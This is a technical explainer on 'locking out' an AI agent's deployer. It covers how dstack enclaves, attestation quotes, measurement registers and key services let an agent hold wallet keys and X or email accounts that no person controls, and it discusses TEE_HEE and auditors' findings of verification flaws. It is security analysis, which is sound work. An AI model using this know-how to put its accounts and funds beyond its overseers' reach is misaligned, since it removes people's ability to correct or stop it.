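# Locking a deployer out of an AI agent's keys and accounts with a hardware enclave

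## What locking out the deployer means

Some AI agents hold cryptocurrency and run their own email and social-media accounts. Such an agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as sending a payment or publishing a post, and then carries them out. The deployer is the person or company that configures and launches the agent. The deployer has usually opened the agent's accounts too, and so knows the passwords and may have a copy of the wallet key.

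Since 2024 developers have tried to keep these secrets from the deployer by running the agent inside a hardware enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the processor shields from the machine's owner. Software in the enclave creates the wallet key and replaces the account passwords with new ones that no person has seen. Much of this work uses dstack, an open-source framework for running ordinary software containers in enclaves, and Phala Cloud, a hosting service built on it. Developers often build the agent itself with ElizaOS, an agent framework. If the method works, the deployer can watch the account but not use it, like everybody else.

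The method addresses a problem that Nous Research, an AI company, illustrated with Truth Terminal, a popular AI account on X. A person copied the model's replies into X by hand. Followers couldn't check whether the person had copied them faithfully, because anyone with the password could post under the agent's name. Promising to forget the password doesn't help, because people can't forget on purpose and a copy may remain in a notebook or a backup. Even an honest deployer can't show that no copy exists.

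### Enclaves and attestation quotes

An enclave can protect a single process, as Intel's SGX does, or a whole virtual machine, as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025, *Dstack*). dstack runs agents in confidential virtual machines (CVMs). The host's operating system can start and stop a CVM but can't read its memory.

A follower on X sees only posts, so even with shielded memory, they have to take the enclave on trust. To check it, they need an attestation quote, a hardware-signed statement that identifies the software in the enclave. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that operate TDX machines, describes how a quote is produced. The CVM requests a report from the processor, which fills it with measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of loaded software and configuration. The CVM then passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small separate enclave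 on the same machine, which checks that the report originated there and signs it to produce the quote.

enclaive's *DCAP Attestation Framework* describes the chain of certificates that links the signature to Intel. Intel's root certificate backs a certificate for a key specific to each device. The device uses that key to certify the Quoting Enclave's key, which signs the quote. Anyone with the certificates and Intel's revocation lists can check the whole chain without asking the deployer for anything. A careful verifier also checks that the machine has current security patches and, as Phala's *Verify the Platform* recommends, that debug mode is off, because debugging interfaces can expose an enclave's secrets.

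### What the measurement registers contain

TDX keeps the measurements in registers. MRTD is fixed when the CVM starts, and software inside the CVM can extend RTMR0 to RTMR3 as it runs. The *TEE Attestation Guide for dstack Applications*, which covers dstack version 0.5.4, gives their contents as follows.

| Register | Contents on dstack | What records it |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware, the first code to run | Intel's TDX module |
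| RTMR0 | Virtual hardware: processor count, memory size, devices | The firmware |
| RTMR1 | Linux kernel | The firmware |
| RTMR2 | Kernel command line, including a hash of the root filesystem, and the initrd (a small startup filesystem) | The kernel |
| RTMR3 | App identity, compose hash, instance identifier, key provider | The initrd |

The agent's own code appears only in the last row. The compose hash is the hash of the dstack manifest, the file that lists an application's containers and settings. The app identity is the identifier dstack uses to derive the application's keys.

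An RTMR starts at zero, and each new event changes it by a rule that Phala's *Attestation Fields Reference* gives for RTMR3:

`RTMR3_new = SHA384(RTMR3_old || SHA384(event))`

Here SHA384 is a hash function with a 48-byte output, and the two bars mean joining two strings. Software can add events but can't remove them or set the register to a value it chooses. The CVM publishes a log of the events alongside the quote. The log isn't signed and doesn't need to be, because a verifier can run the logged events through the rule. If the result equals the RTMR3 in the quote, the log is genuine.

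The right-hand column of the table matters as much as the contents, because each register is only as trustworthy as the software that fills it. A deployer can boot a modified operating system that writes an honest agent's compose hash into RTMR3 while running something else. The modified system would change the values in the earlier registers, so a matching compose hash proves nothing unless MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 also match a known build of dstack.

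Published descriptions of these registers disagree. Nous Research described MRTD as a hash of the entire virtual machine image and its runtime parameters. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), an independent review that Phala commissioned, describes the firmware as contributing to both MRTD and RTMR0, and puts the initrd in RTMR1 with the kernel. Phala's *Attestation Integration* puts the kernel in RTMR0 and its command line in RTMR1, but it covers a variant for Google's cloud, where the layout may actually differ. The table is the safest guide for dstack itself because Phala's two reference pages on the registers agree with it.

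A verifier who recomputes every value can mostly ignore the disagreement over what MRTD covers. The dstack developers publish the operating system's source code and a tool, dstack-mr, that calculates MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 from a finished build. But a verifier who relies on the Nous Research description and compares only MRTD would be checking only the firmware on dstack. An agent that emails its new password to the deployer would pass that check.

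### Report data

Every quote also has a 64-byte field, the report data, which the software in the enclave can fill with anything. It usually holds a public key or the hash of one. zkSecurity explains that a quote meant to support an encrypted connection needs this because an attacker could otherwise present an honest enclave's valid quote with the attacker's own key. The field can also hold a random number from the verifier. Phala's *Chain of Trust* recommends this to guard against the replay of old quotes, which can't contain a number the verifier picked later.

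The hardware signs the report data without examining it and has no direct access to X's database, so any program can get a quote containing the name of a famous X account. The name is evidence of who controls the account only if the measurements identify a program that puts it in the report data under known conditions, such as after changing the account's password, and someone has read the program to confirm this.

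### Who can do what before a lockout

The table lists the powers six relevant parties have over an agent on an ordinary server, and what changes when the agent moves into an enclave but nobody has yet replaced a password.

| Party | On an ordinary server | With an enclave, before any lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Logs in, posts, deletes posts, copies the wallet key, changes the code | Still knows every password set earlier and still chooses the code |
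| Host operator (runs the physical machine) | Reads memory and disk, cuts power or network | Can't read memory, can still cut power and network |
| Key-service operator (if a separate service supplies the agent's keys) | Can copy every key the service issues | Can't, provided the service runs honest code in its own enclave |
| Chip maker | No special role | Certifies the keys behind every quote, so it could also certify a false one |
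| Web platform, such as X or a mail provider | Resets passwords, suspends accounts or hands them over | The same |
| Outside verifier | Sees posts and payments but not who made them | Can compare a quote with published code |

One person may hold several of these roles. A deployer who owns the server is also the host operator, and if they also run the key service, what appear to be two safeguards depend on one person.

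*Network-level Censorship*, a post on the forum of the Ethereum research group Flashbots, points out that all traffic to and from an enclave still passes through the host. Encryption keeps the host from reading the traffic, but the host can drop it and so prevent an agent from reaching X to change a password.

Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* treats the cloud platform and the host as untrusted. It also lists a "covert deployer attack", in which the deployer secretly changes the application after launch. dstack defends against this with a key service that gives keys only to code whose measurements are registered on a blockchain. This constrains a deployer who changes the code, but not one who leaves it alone and logs in to X with a password they already have, because that login doesn't go through dstack.

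### Keys and passwords

Whoever knows the private key of an Ethereum address controls the money there, and the key is a very large random number. Software in the enclave can generate that number. If the software never outputs it, no person has ever held the key, and the deployer has no earlier copy to delete.

A password works differently, because X keeps a record of the account in its own database and admits anyone whose password matches it. The enclave can only ask X to change the password, as any user would, after which the old one stops working. There may be other ways into the account, such as a reset link sent by email or to a phone, a browser that is still logged in, or an app that holds an OAuth token (a credential that lets a program act on an account without the password). X can also change the record at any time, and no enclave can prevent that.

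Nous Research mentions an alternative to having the agent take over the account. The agent could sign each post with its wallet key, and readers could treat only signed posts as the agent's. But few people on X check signatures, and a deployer with the password could still delete the agent's posts or publish unsigned ones to followers who don't check.

### The pattern and where it came from

The approach that developers have settled on runs, in outline, like this:

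1. Software in the enclave generates a wallet key.
2. It takes over the agent's mailbox by setting a new password there.
3. It takes over the social account in the same way and links it to that mailbox.
4. It cuts other access, such as phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions.
5. It publishes a quote, which outsiders can compare with the agent's source code.

The mailbox comes before the account because whoever reads the mailbox can reset the account's password.

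The pattern became public with TEE_HEE, an agent that Nous Research built with Teleport, a project for sharing social accounts through enclaves. Phala dates the agent's launch to 29 October 2024. TEE_HEE ran on an early version of dstack using Intel TDX, and had its own X account and Ethereum address. Its software reset the X password, then immediately requested a quote with the account's name in the report data, which is the conditional use of that field described above.

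The experiment's result is limited in two ways. The language model ran outside the enclave, so the team had to trust OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models, to return the model's answers faithfully. The enclave could keep the password from the deployer, but it could not prove where the agent's words came from. The team also set the lockout to expire seven days after launch, when the software printed the account credentials to a debug log so that a human administrator could recover the account.

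An earlier paper, *DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018), used an enclave to let the owner of an account lend it to someone else without revealing the password. The owner sends the password to an SGX enclave with a policy, such as a spending limit or a rule that the borrower may reply only to certain emails. The borrower then reaches the website through the enclave, which enforces the policy. The system worked with email, PayPal, card payments and general website logins, and needed no cooperation from the sites.

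DelegaTEE, though, protects the owner, who keeps the password throughout. Locking out a deployer requires protecting the account against its owner. Matetic and colleagues also noted that attestation identifies the code in an enclave but not who controls the machine. They dealt with this by having the owner and borrower agree on a secret beforehand, but a stranger who reads an agent's posts has no such arrangement with anyone.

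Teleport came between the two. Its prototype, *teleport-gramine-rs*, issued links that let another person post once from a user's X account. Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, in *TEE-enabled Social Games*, describe using it for a livestreamed magic show in which volunteers' accounts tweeted together. The enclave held the volunteers' OAuth tokens, and its code allowed one tweet for each. The volunteers kept their accounts and could withdraw consent at any time. Sun and colleagues call this "partial encumbrance" and reserve "full encumbrance" for cases where the enclave holds the account itself. They judged the partial form sufficient for a magic show, where little was at stake. TEE_HEE attempted the full one. (Andrew Miller is a co-author of both DelegaTEE and the magic-show post, so the line of descent is fairly direct.)

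### Lockout and how to test for it

A deployer is locked out when it neither holds nor can obtain any credential that controls the agent's wallet or accounts. A deployer whose password no longer works but whose phone number can still receive a reset code is not locked out. TEE_HEE's deployer was not fully locked out, because it could get the credentials back by waiting a week. A locked-out deployer may still be able to shut the agent down. The TEE_HEE team acknowledged that it could turn off the one machine that ran the agent, but doing so would not have let the team act as the agent.

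Applying the definition to a particular secret means asking who could obtain it, how, and whether an outsider would see them do it. The first question has to cover parties other than the deployer, because a deployer can collude with a host operator or persuade a platform's support staff to restore an account.

TEE_HEE's X password shows how the test works. The deployer could obtain the password by waiting seven days, and outsiders could know this in advance because the team had announced the timer and published the code. If the software had instead overlooked a linked phone number, the deployer could have obtained the account by requesting a reset code. Followers would not have noticed, because the posts and the quote issued on launch day would have looked the same.

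## Generating a wallet key inside the enclave and tying it to an attestation quote

An agent's software can create a wallet key on its own, which makes the key the simplest secret to keep from a deployer. The software draws a random number, computes a public key and an address from it, and puts a hash of the public key in the report data of a quote. It then publishes the quote with the public key. Outsiders can check which software announced the address and that it ran in a genuine enclave, but they can't tell from the quote alone whether the deployer has a copy of the private key.

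### Randomness the host can't influence

Anyone who can guess the random number used to generate the key can compute the key. A host operator who could control that number could compute the same key on another machine without reading the enclave's memory.

Linux normally gathers randomness from the timing of interrupts, the signals devices use to get the processor's attention. In a CVM the host controls that timing, as Intel warns in its specification for Linux kernels running under TDX. The host can't control RDRAND, a processor instruction that returns numbers from a random-number generator on the chip. *x86/coco* (Donenfeld, 2024), a change to the Linux kernel, makes the kernel take 256 bits from RDRAND at boot and stop the machine if it can't get them. Donenfeld describes RDRAND as the only source of randomness a CVM has left, because a malicious host can observe or modify nearly all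 its other inputs. An ordinary computer has other sources and can carry on if RDRAND is broken, but a CVM might end up with predictable keys.

dstack also starts the kernel with two settings. `random.trust_cpu=y` lets the kernel count RDRAND output as good randomness early in the boot, and `random.trust_bootloader=n` stops it from counting whatever the bootloader supplies. zkSecurity found both settings in place but didn't consider them enough without a guarantee that the kernel really mixes in RDRAND output, which is what Donenfeld's change provides. A verifier can check for all of this, because the settings go into RTMR2 and the kernel into RTMR1.

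A host that can't control the randomness might still try to read it. When a dstack CVM starts, it copies configuration files from a folder it shares with the host. zkSecurity found that the host could replace one of these files with a link to the CVM's own memory, which at that stage contains the system's randomness. The CVM would then copy its memory in place of the configuration file. Extracting that copy would have been hard, since it had to leak through error messages or public logs. The dstack developers have fixed the flaw.

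All this protects only a program that uses the kernel's randomness. A program that computed the wallet key from the time of day would produce a guessable key on a perfectly seeded machine, and its quote would look no different. (An agent can also get its wallet key from a key service, which the next section covers.)

### From the key to the quote

For an Ethereum wallet the calculation looks like this:

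```
private key:  sk = random number from 1 to n - 1
public key:   pk = sk · G                      (64 bytes)
address:      last 20 bytes of Keccak256(pk)
report data:  SHA256("agent-wallet-v1" || pk) || nonce
```

G is a fixed point on the elliptic curve that Ethereum uses, and n is the number of distinct points that multiplying G can produce. Computing pk from sk is easy, but recovering sk from pk is infeasible. Keccak256 and SHA256 are hash functions with 32-byte outputs. The nonce is a 32-byte random number from a verifier.

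The last line shows only one possible format, because dstack lets the developer choose. A public key would fill the 64-byte field exactly, leaving no room for a nonce, so hashing the key first makes sense. Phala's *Get Attestation* recommends hashing anything longer than 64 bytes, and Phala's SDK rejects longer input instead of hashing it automatically.

The label "agent-wallet-v1" distinguishes wallet quotes from quotes that the same software makes for other purposes. If the agent also quoted the hash of any document a stranger submitted, then without labels a stranger could submit their own public key and receive a quote that looks like an announcement of the agent's wallet. If the software puts a different label in front of each kind of data, the two hashes can't match. dstack's code for TLS certificates, which zkSecurity reproduces, likewise takes a content type along with the public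 key.

To request the quote, the agent's container needs access to the local socket file `/var/run/dstack.sock`. The software sends the report data through it and gets back the quote and the event log. Phala suggests publishing these at one web address and the application's configuration at another. Its sample code for the quote passes an empty string as the report data, so a developer who copies it unchanged will publish a genuine quote that isn't tied to any wallet.

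### Checking the quote for an Ethereum address

Suppose an agent claims an Ethereum address. A verifier sends a nonce and receives the public key, the quote, the event log, the manifest and a description of the virtual machine. The verifier also needs supporting data from Intel, which Phala lists as certificate chains, revocation lists, patch-level information and the identity of the approved Quoting Enclave. The checks then run in this order:

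| Check | What the verifier does | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Signature chain | Follows the signature through the Quoting Enclave's key to Intel's root certificate | A quote made by ordinary software, such as a simulator |
| Revocation | Looks up the certificates in Intel's lists and checks the patch level | A machine with a known compromise or missing patches |
| Debug flag | Confirms that the first byte of `td_attributes` is zero | A CVM that the host can inspect |
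| Measurements | Compares MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 with values from dstack-mr | A modified operating system |
| Event log | Replays the log from 48 zero bytes, compares the result with RTMR3, then compares the manifest's hash with the logged compose hash | An invented log or manifest |
| Report data | Recomputes the hash from the label and public key, compares the nonce, and derives the address | A quote for another key, or an old one |

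An example quote that Phala publishes shows some of these values. Its `td_attributes` field is `0000001000000000`, so the first byte is zero and debug mode is off (the non-zero byte further along holds other settings). Its report data begins with `afab9790` and fills all 64 bytes. If that is a hash, nobody can tell what was hashed without the original data. An agent therefore has to publish its public key and the exact format along with the quote.

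The replay should include every RTMR3 entry in the log. Phala's *Verify your application* lists three events, but zkSecurity found others in the source code, and applications can add their own. Replay covers only the digests, so a log could display an acceptable compose hash next to the digest of a different one. The verifier therefore has to hash the displayed content as well.

Phala divides the checks into a basic set, which it considers suitable for most uses, and an advanced set, which includes event-log replay and is meant for applications such as finance. That division doesn't work well for a lockout claim, because nothing connects the log's compose hash to the quote until the verifier replays the log. Phala is right to insist that the checks run outside the CVM, since an agent can't prove its quote is valid just by saying so.

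Software that performs these checks has had serious gaps. dcap-qvl, Phala's library for verifying quotes, originally didn't check revocation lists, although zkSecurity found that Intel's lists already included machines revoked for "Key Compromise". The library also checked only one bit of the debug byte, although Intel requires all eight to be zero. That was harmless at the time because Intel had only reserved the other seven for future use.

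Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) describes a worse problem that came to light in January 2026. Rahul Saxena of the security firm Bluethroat Labs reported that the library didn't require a check of the Quoting Enclave's identity, so a verifier might have accepted a quote from an unauthorized one. dstack's verifier also reported outdated or revoked patch levels without rejecting them. Phala fixed all of these flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. However, a verifier with an old copy of the library could still accept a quote without making all the necessary checks.

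Some verifiers, such as the Rust library *shade-attestation 0.2.0*, also compare the machine's platform identifier with a list of accepted ones. This makes forged quotes (discussed in a later section) somewhat harder to use, because an attacker would need the signing key of a listed machine.

### Certificates that carry a quote

A verifier who contacts an agent over the web also wants to know that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave and not on the deployer's laptop. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, identifies a server by a certificate that contains its public key. dstack uses a variant called RA-TLS ("remote attestation TLS"), adapted from an earlier design for SGX, which puts a quote inside the certificate.

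zkSecurity describes the procedure. Software in the CVM generates a key pair for the connection and requests a quote with the public key in the report data. It attaches the quote and event log to a certificate request, and a certificate authority signs the result. The client checks that authority's signature, extracts the quote and goes through much the same checks as for a wallet, ending with a comparison between the report data and the public key in the certificate.

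The comparison is easy to forget because every earlier check can pass without it. A client that skips it can't tell an honest enclave's certificate from one in which an attacker has put the same quote next to their own key. The equivalent attack on a wallet takes even less work. A dishonest deployer can publish the honest agent's quote next to their own address and wait for payments, without running an enclave.

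An agent could also leave its wallet's public key out of the report data and send the address over an RA-TLS connection instead. That may satisfy the client, but TLS doesn't normally leave a signed record of what the server sent, so the client can't prove the address to anyone else. A quote over the wallet's public key is better evidence for the public because anyone can check it.

### Showing that a quote is recent

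An old quote's signature stays valid even if the deployer has since installed new code or Intel has revoked the machine's certificate. If a quote contains a nonce that the verifier sent, the enclave produced the quote after receiving that nonce. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* demonstrates a command-line tool with separate options for the expected nonce and the revocation check.

Only the person who chose a nonce can be sure it was new. For all anyone else knows, the deployer picked it months earlier. For a public announcement, the software can use the hash of a recent block from Ethereum or another blockchain instead. Nobody could have known the hash before the block existed, and anyone can look up when that was. The host could pass the enclave an old block hash, but this would only make the quote look older than it is.

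The block hash shows that the enclave produced the quote after that block. The agent can also establish a latest possible time by recording a hash of the quote on the blockchain. If the quote contains the hash of a block from noon and the record appears at 12:05, the enclave produced the quote within those five minutes.

A timestamp is weaker because a CVM has no clock of its own that it can fully trust. Phala's sample code includes the machine's current time in the data it hashes. But Intel says that without an authenticated time server, a TDX machine takes the time from Linux's real-time clock, which developers haven't yet hardened against a hostile host.

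Saxena also raised freshness as a problem with RA-TLS. The quote in a dstack certificate covers the certificate's key, so the same quote is reused across many connections. Phala kept the design, arguing that an attacker could exploit it only after extracting the key from a production CVM, and that the right response would then be to stop accepting the affected measurements. The argument is reasonable, but the response depends on somebody noticing the extraction. Fresh quotes also don't help with a copied wallet key, because an enclave can keep producing them while the deployer holds a copy.

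### A generated key and an imported key

A quote that passes every check proves only that a genuine processor ran software with these measurements and that software in the CVM supplied these 64 bytes. Those bytes could be the hash of a public key whose private half has never been in the enclave.

Compare two agents that differ in one line:

```
Generating agent:  sk = random_key()
Importing agent:   sk = setting("WALLET_KEY")
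```

From there on, both agents compute the public key, hash it with the same label and request a quote. The importing agent's deployer made the key outside the enclave and still has it. Yet both quotes are valid, have the same format and contain report data that matches the published key. Only the code measurements differ, and they are hashes, so somebody has to read the code behind them to learn where the key came from.

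Reading the code may not show whether the key was generated or imported if the program can do either. Developers often write programs that use the key in the settings if there is one and otherwise generate one. dstack includes the names of permitted settings in the manifest, and so in the compose hash, but it doesn't measure their values. Such a program would have the same compose hash whether or not the deployer had supplied a key, so a verifier should reject it. The developer could fix this by removing the import option, or by having the program use the label "generated" or "imported" according to what it did.

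The measured software can also be so flexible that a verifier learns very little from reading it. zkSecurity reproduces a dstack manifest that runs Jupyter, a web tool for writing and running code, with administrator rights and access to the quote channel. Anyone who can log in to that notebook can request a quote over any key. Phala also used a Jupyter notebook as the example application in an older guide that recommended putting a public key in a quote. A notebook is fine for learning how quotes work, but it can't support a claim that the person with its password is locked out of the key.

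The hashes must also be linked to readable source code. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a post about dstack on the Flashbots forum, treats developers as potential adversaries and warns that a deployer can publish one program and run another. Reproducible builds solve this by letting anyone compile the source and compare the result. The post also proposes building the program inside a verified CVM, which is easier for complicated software, but concedes that this protects the build without ensuring the quality of the code. The manifest must also identify each container image by its hash. zkSecurity found that if a manifest uses a changeable name such as "latest", the compose hash stays the same when someone replaces the image.

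ElizaOS's *TEE Integration* does not separate these questions. It states that keys derived in an enclave "cannot be extracted" from it and "can be verified through attestation". The attestation data it describes contains an agent identifier, a public key and an optional subject. This data is enough to link a key to an agent, but whether anyone can extract the key depends on ElizaOS's code, the plugins the developer added and everything else in the CVM that can access the key.

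### What exclusive possession requires

Cryptographers have studied the same situation, which they call key encumbrance, usually with a different worry. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet that lets people rent out or share a blockchain address. Many systems assume that each address belongs to one person, and the wallet breaks that assumption. A voter, for example, could sell a vote by giving the buyer control of an address that the voter can't use in the meantime. Like an agent's followers, the buyer needs assurance that the person who set up the key can't secretly use it.

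Austgen and colleagues define an encumbered key as one that no user or administrator knows or manages directly. An application generates it and enforces rules on its use for the key's whole life. They write the rules as a function:

`Γ(P, m, st) → {0, 1}`

P is the person requesting a signature, m is the message to be signed, and st is the current state, such as the time and earlier transactions. The wallet signs only if Γ = 1. In the implementation, a new key starts with Γ = 0 for everyone, so nobody can get a signature. Whoever requested the key becomes its access manager and can grant permissions.

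For an agent, the choice of access manager matters as much as the secrecy of the key. If the deployer is the access manager, or if the agent signs any transaction the deployer sends it, the deployer controls the money without seeing the key. Austgen and colleagues also describe an "autonomous wallet", in which a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) is the access manager. This arrangement is closer to what locking out the deployer requires.

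A deployer could also have the agent sign a large payment during testing and send it to the network after the lockout, because Ethereum transactions don't expire. Each transaction has a sequence number, and Austgen and colleagues' wallet signs only for the current one, so a person whose permission has expired can use at most one leftover transaction. That is a good limit for a rental, but one transaction is enough to empty an agent's wallet. It's safer for the agent to generate a new key at the moment of lockout and never sign anything for the deployer with it.

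*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues) addresses the opposite problem, which is how a voter can prove that their key is *not* encumbered, so that a vote buyer can't rely on controlling it. One of its methods uses an enclave program that generates or imports a key, gives it to the user on request, and produces an attestation that it does so. As with the importing agent, someone outside the enclave can have the key, but here that is intended. A valid quote over a public key can therefore support either the claim that a person holds the private key or the claim that nobody does, depending entirely on the program.

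A proof of complete knowledge for an agent's address would show that the lockout had failed, but a deployer with a secret copy of the key has no reason to produce one, so the absence of a proof is not evidence that the lockout worked.

For the enclave to have exclusive possession, the measured code must generate the key itself from randomness that nobody else can see. No code with access to the key, including later versions of the agent, may ever output it, even in a log or backup. The signing rules must exclude the deployer, who must also hold no earlier signatures that are still usable. These conditions must hold for as long as the address holds money. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) notes that an encumbered wallet loses its guarantees if the key ever leaks, and a wallet key can't be reset like a password. An agent that started with the deployer's key can't fix this by deleting the deployer's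 copy, because it can't know how many copies exist. It has to generate a new key and move the money to the new address.

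## Deriving an agent's keys from a key service

If an agent generates a random wallet key and keeps it only in the CVM's memory, the key disappears when the CVM stops, and nobody can ever spend the money at its address. A failed power supply or a host operator switching off the machine can cause this. Hosted agents on dstack therefore usually get their keys from a key service (KMS), which can compute the same key again for another machine. But a service that can recompute an agent's key could also spend the agent's money, so locking out the deployer depends on who controls the service as well as on the agent's own code.

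### Why encrypting a random key isn't enough

The agent could store its random key on an encrypted disk, but then the disk's key has to be stored somewhere too. Intel's SGX derives such keys from a secret inside the processor. Zhou and colleagues object that only that processor can then read the data, so the data is lost if the machine breaks. Nobody can change the processor's secret either, so a machine whose secret has leaked stays compromised even after Intel patches the flaw that leaked it.

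Zhou and Yin, in *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, proposed moving key derivation from the processor to a software service. The service would check each enclave's quote and give it keys that don't depend on the machine, so that an application could keep its identity and signing keys when it moved to another machine. One commenter found the name misleading because the service still relies on Intel's hardware to verify that enclaves are genuine, and the proposers agreed. dstack's key service, dstack-KMS, grew out of this proposal.

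### The derivation tree

dstack-KMS holds two root keys. *Nitro-KMS Walkthrough*, a Phala guide, lists them as `root-ca.key`, which backs certificates, and `root-k256.key`, which uses secp256k1, the elliptic curve behind Ethereum wallets. The service doesn't store each agent's keys. It computes them on request:

```
application key:  HKDF(root_k256_key, app_id)
environment key:  HKDF(root_ca_key,   app_id, environment label)
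disk key:         HKDF(root_ca_key,   app_id, instance_id, disk label)
```

The two labels are fixed strings, `env-encrypt-key` and `app-disk-crypt-key`. HKDF is a standard function for turning one secret into many keys. For a 32-byte key it has two steps:

```
extract:  prk = HMAC(salt, secret)
expand:   key = HMAC(prk, info || 0x01)
```

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. The same inputs always give the same output, but someone who knows one output can't use it to compute the secret key or another output. So an attacker who breaks into one agent's CVM gets that agent's keys but not those of other agents.

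The labels that keep keys apart belong in `info`. The security firm Trail of Bits warns in *Best practices for key derivation* (2025) against putting a username in `salt`, because an attacker who controls the salt can weaken the result. The guide's shorthand for dstack doesn't separate the two inputs, so an auditor has to check the code to see which one holds the labels.

The disk key encrypts the CVM's storage and depends on the instance identity, so two copies of an agent have different disk keys. OAuth3 Enclave's *Security Model* describes a typical use, in which all of an application's container volumes sit on one encrypted disk and the KMS supplies the disk key at boot. The environment key protects the settings that the deployer supplies, such as API keys. Every copy of the agent has to read the same settings, so this key does not depend on the instance identity.

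An agent that generates its own wallet key and saves it to this disk still depends on the KMS to keep that key secret, because anyone with the root CA key and a copy of the disk can decrypt the disk and read the wallet key.

An earlier design had more inputs. Zhou and Yin, in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, gave this example:

`SealingKey_epoch = KDF(RootKey, (deployer_id, app_hash, nonce, "seal", epoch))`

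Here `app_hash` identifies the code and `epoch` is a counter, so the key changes whenever the code is updated or the counter advances. The formulas in the Phala guide contain neither. On Phala's Onchain KMS, the application's identifier is the address of a smart contract and stays the same through updates, although Zhou and colleagues still describe it as a hash of the application's code and configuration. A wallet needs a stable identifier because otherwise every bug fix would leave the money at an address the agent could no longer use. However, a new version of the code also receives the old version's keys, so it matters a great deal who can approve new code (the subject of the next section).

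### From the root key to an Ethereum address

A program in the CVM asks for a key by giving a path, which is a name the developer chooses. The request goes to the guest agent, a dstack program that runs in every CVM and holds the application key. For the path `wallet/ethereum` the whole calculation is:

```
application key:  a  = HKDF(root_k256_key, app_id)
path key:         w  = KDF(a, "wallet/ethereum")
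private key:      sk = SHA256(w)
public key:       pk = sk · G
address:          last 20 bytes of Keccak256(pk)
```

KDF is a key derivation function such as HKDF. The deployer normally knows the app identity and the path, as does anyone else who has read the agent's source code. But the deployer can't compute the private key without either the application key or the root key.

A helper function in Phala's SDK performs the SHA256 step. An older helper, which Phala keeps only for migration, skips it and so produces a different address from the same path key. A developer who switches helpers without moving the money first will find the new wallet empty.

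The function that returns the path key, `getKey`, also accepts a "purpose", such as "mainnet". Phala's documentation contradicts itself on whether the purpose affects the key. The SDK's description includes the purpose among the inputs that determine the key, but Phala's guide to the function states that only the path determines it and that the purpose goes into a signature. If the guide is right, a program that asks for "mainnet" and "testnet" keys at the same path gets the same key twice. Using a different path for each purpose produces different keys in either case.

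### What the signature chain proves

`getKey` returns the key along with a chain of signatures that lets outsiders check where the key came from. The KMS uses its secp256k1 root key to sign the application's public key, and the application key then signs the path key's public half together with the purpose. Zhou and Yin's protocol puts the root's public key on a blockchain so that anyone can check such a chain and learn which application the wallet belongs to.

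This helps with the problem of imported keys. A deployer who made a wallet key outside the enclave can put its hash in a quote, but can't get a signature chain for it if the guest agent signs only keys it has derived itself.

Somebody with a stolen root key could compute the application key on a laptop and produce the same signatures, so the chain doesn't prove that the key was derived inside a genuine enclave, although Phala describes it as proof of this. The application key also survives updates, so an outsider can't tell from the chain whether the honest version of the agent or a later dishonest one requested the wallet key. The outsider still needs a quote for that.

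### ElizaOS and the secret salt

ElizaOS has a plugin for deriving wallet keys in an enclave. Its functions take a path and a subject, and return an Ed25519 key pair for Solana or an ECDSA key pair for Ethereum. The deployer supplies a setting called `WALLET_SECRET_SALT`. The example in ElizaOS's Python version passes "my-secret-salt" as the path and "solana" or "evm" as the subject, so the salt is the path.

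The deployer usually knows the salt because they typed it, but knowing the salt and the path `wallet/ethereum` doesn't let them derive the key without the application key. The salt is useful to them only if they can get their own program approved under the same app identity, because that program could request the key at that path from the guest agent.

A long random salt offers some protection against a different adversary, someone with the root key, who would also have to guess the path. A salt like "my-secret-salt" would be quick to guess. But the salt reaches the CVM encrypted with the environment key, which the same person can compute. If they also have a copy of the encrypted settings, they can decrypt the salt.

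The deployer can also change the agent's address by changing the salt, which changes the path. According to Phala, a deployer can change the value of an existing setting with a single request, even under Onchain KMS, and needs a blockchain transaction only when the list of setting names changes. A deployer could therefore switch the agent to an empty wallet without leaving a public record. The deployer couldn't spend the money in the old wallet, but neither could the agent until somebody restored the old salt. A developer can prevent this by writing the path into the code, where the compose hash covers it as long as the manifest pins the container image by its hash.

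The subject probably doesn't separate the Solana and Ethereum keys as well as it appears to. In Phala's SDK, a subject is the name on a TLS certificate. If the older function behind the plugin treats the subject the same way, both wallets come from the same secret. Two agents in the same CVM with the same salt would then share a wallet.

Anyone modernising the plugin could also make a mistake when replacing that older function, `deriveKey`. According to Phala's earlier guide to creating wallets, `deriveKey` always returns the same key for the same identifier. Phala's migration table now lists `getTlsKey` as its replacement, but `getTlsKey` returns a new random key on every call. That is fine for certificates, but an agent that used it for a wallet would lose access to its money at the first restart.

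### How keys reach an agent at boot

Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* describes the route from boot to release, and the walkthrough fills in the messages. On a TDX machine it goes roughly like this:

1. The CVM boots and fills its measurement registers.
2. Software in the CVM makes a temporary RA-TLS certificate containing its quote.
3. The CVM connects to the KMS with this certificate, and each side checks the other's quote.
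4. The KMS compares the CVM's measurements with the approved values. Under Onchain KMS it reads these from a blockchain.
5. If everything matches, the KMS derives the keys and sends them over the encrypted connection.
6. The guest agent unlocks the disk and answers key requests from the containers through `/var/run/dstack.sock`.

Phala's *Code Walkthrough and KT Materials* traces every request from an application to the KMS and back. However, the reply in step 5 contains the application key, so the guest agent can derive path keys without asking again. Removing a measurement from the blockchain, which Phala lists as the way to revoke an application's access, therefore stops the next boot but doesn't take the key away from a CVM that already has it. In Zhou and Yin's protocol, the service could withhold the next epoch's key from such a machine, but Phala's service can't do this because its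 formula has no epoch.

The mutual check in step 3 gives limited assurance to an outsider who didn't witness it. A dishonest deployer could run a modified KMS that prints its root key, then connect an honest agent to it. The agent's compose hash and operating system would be correct, but the deployer could use the root key to compute the agent's wallet key. A later section covers the dstack project's test service, which applies no policy.

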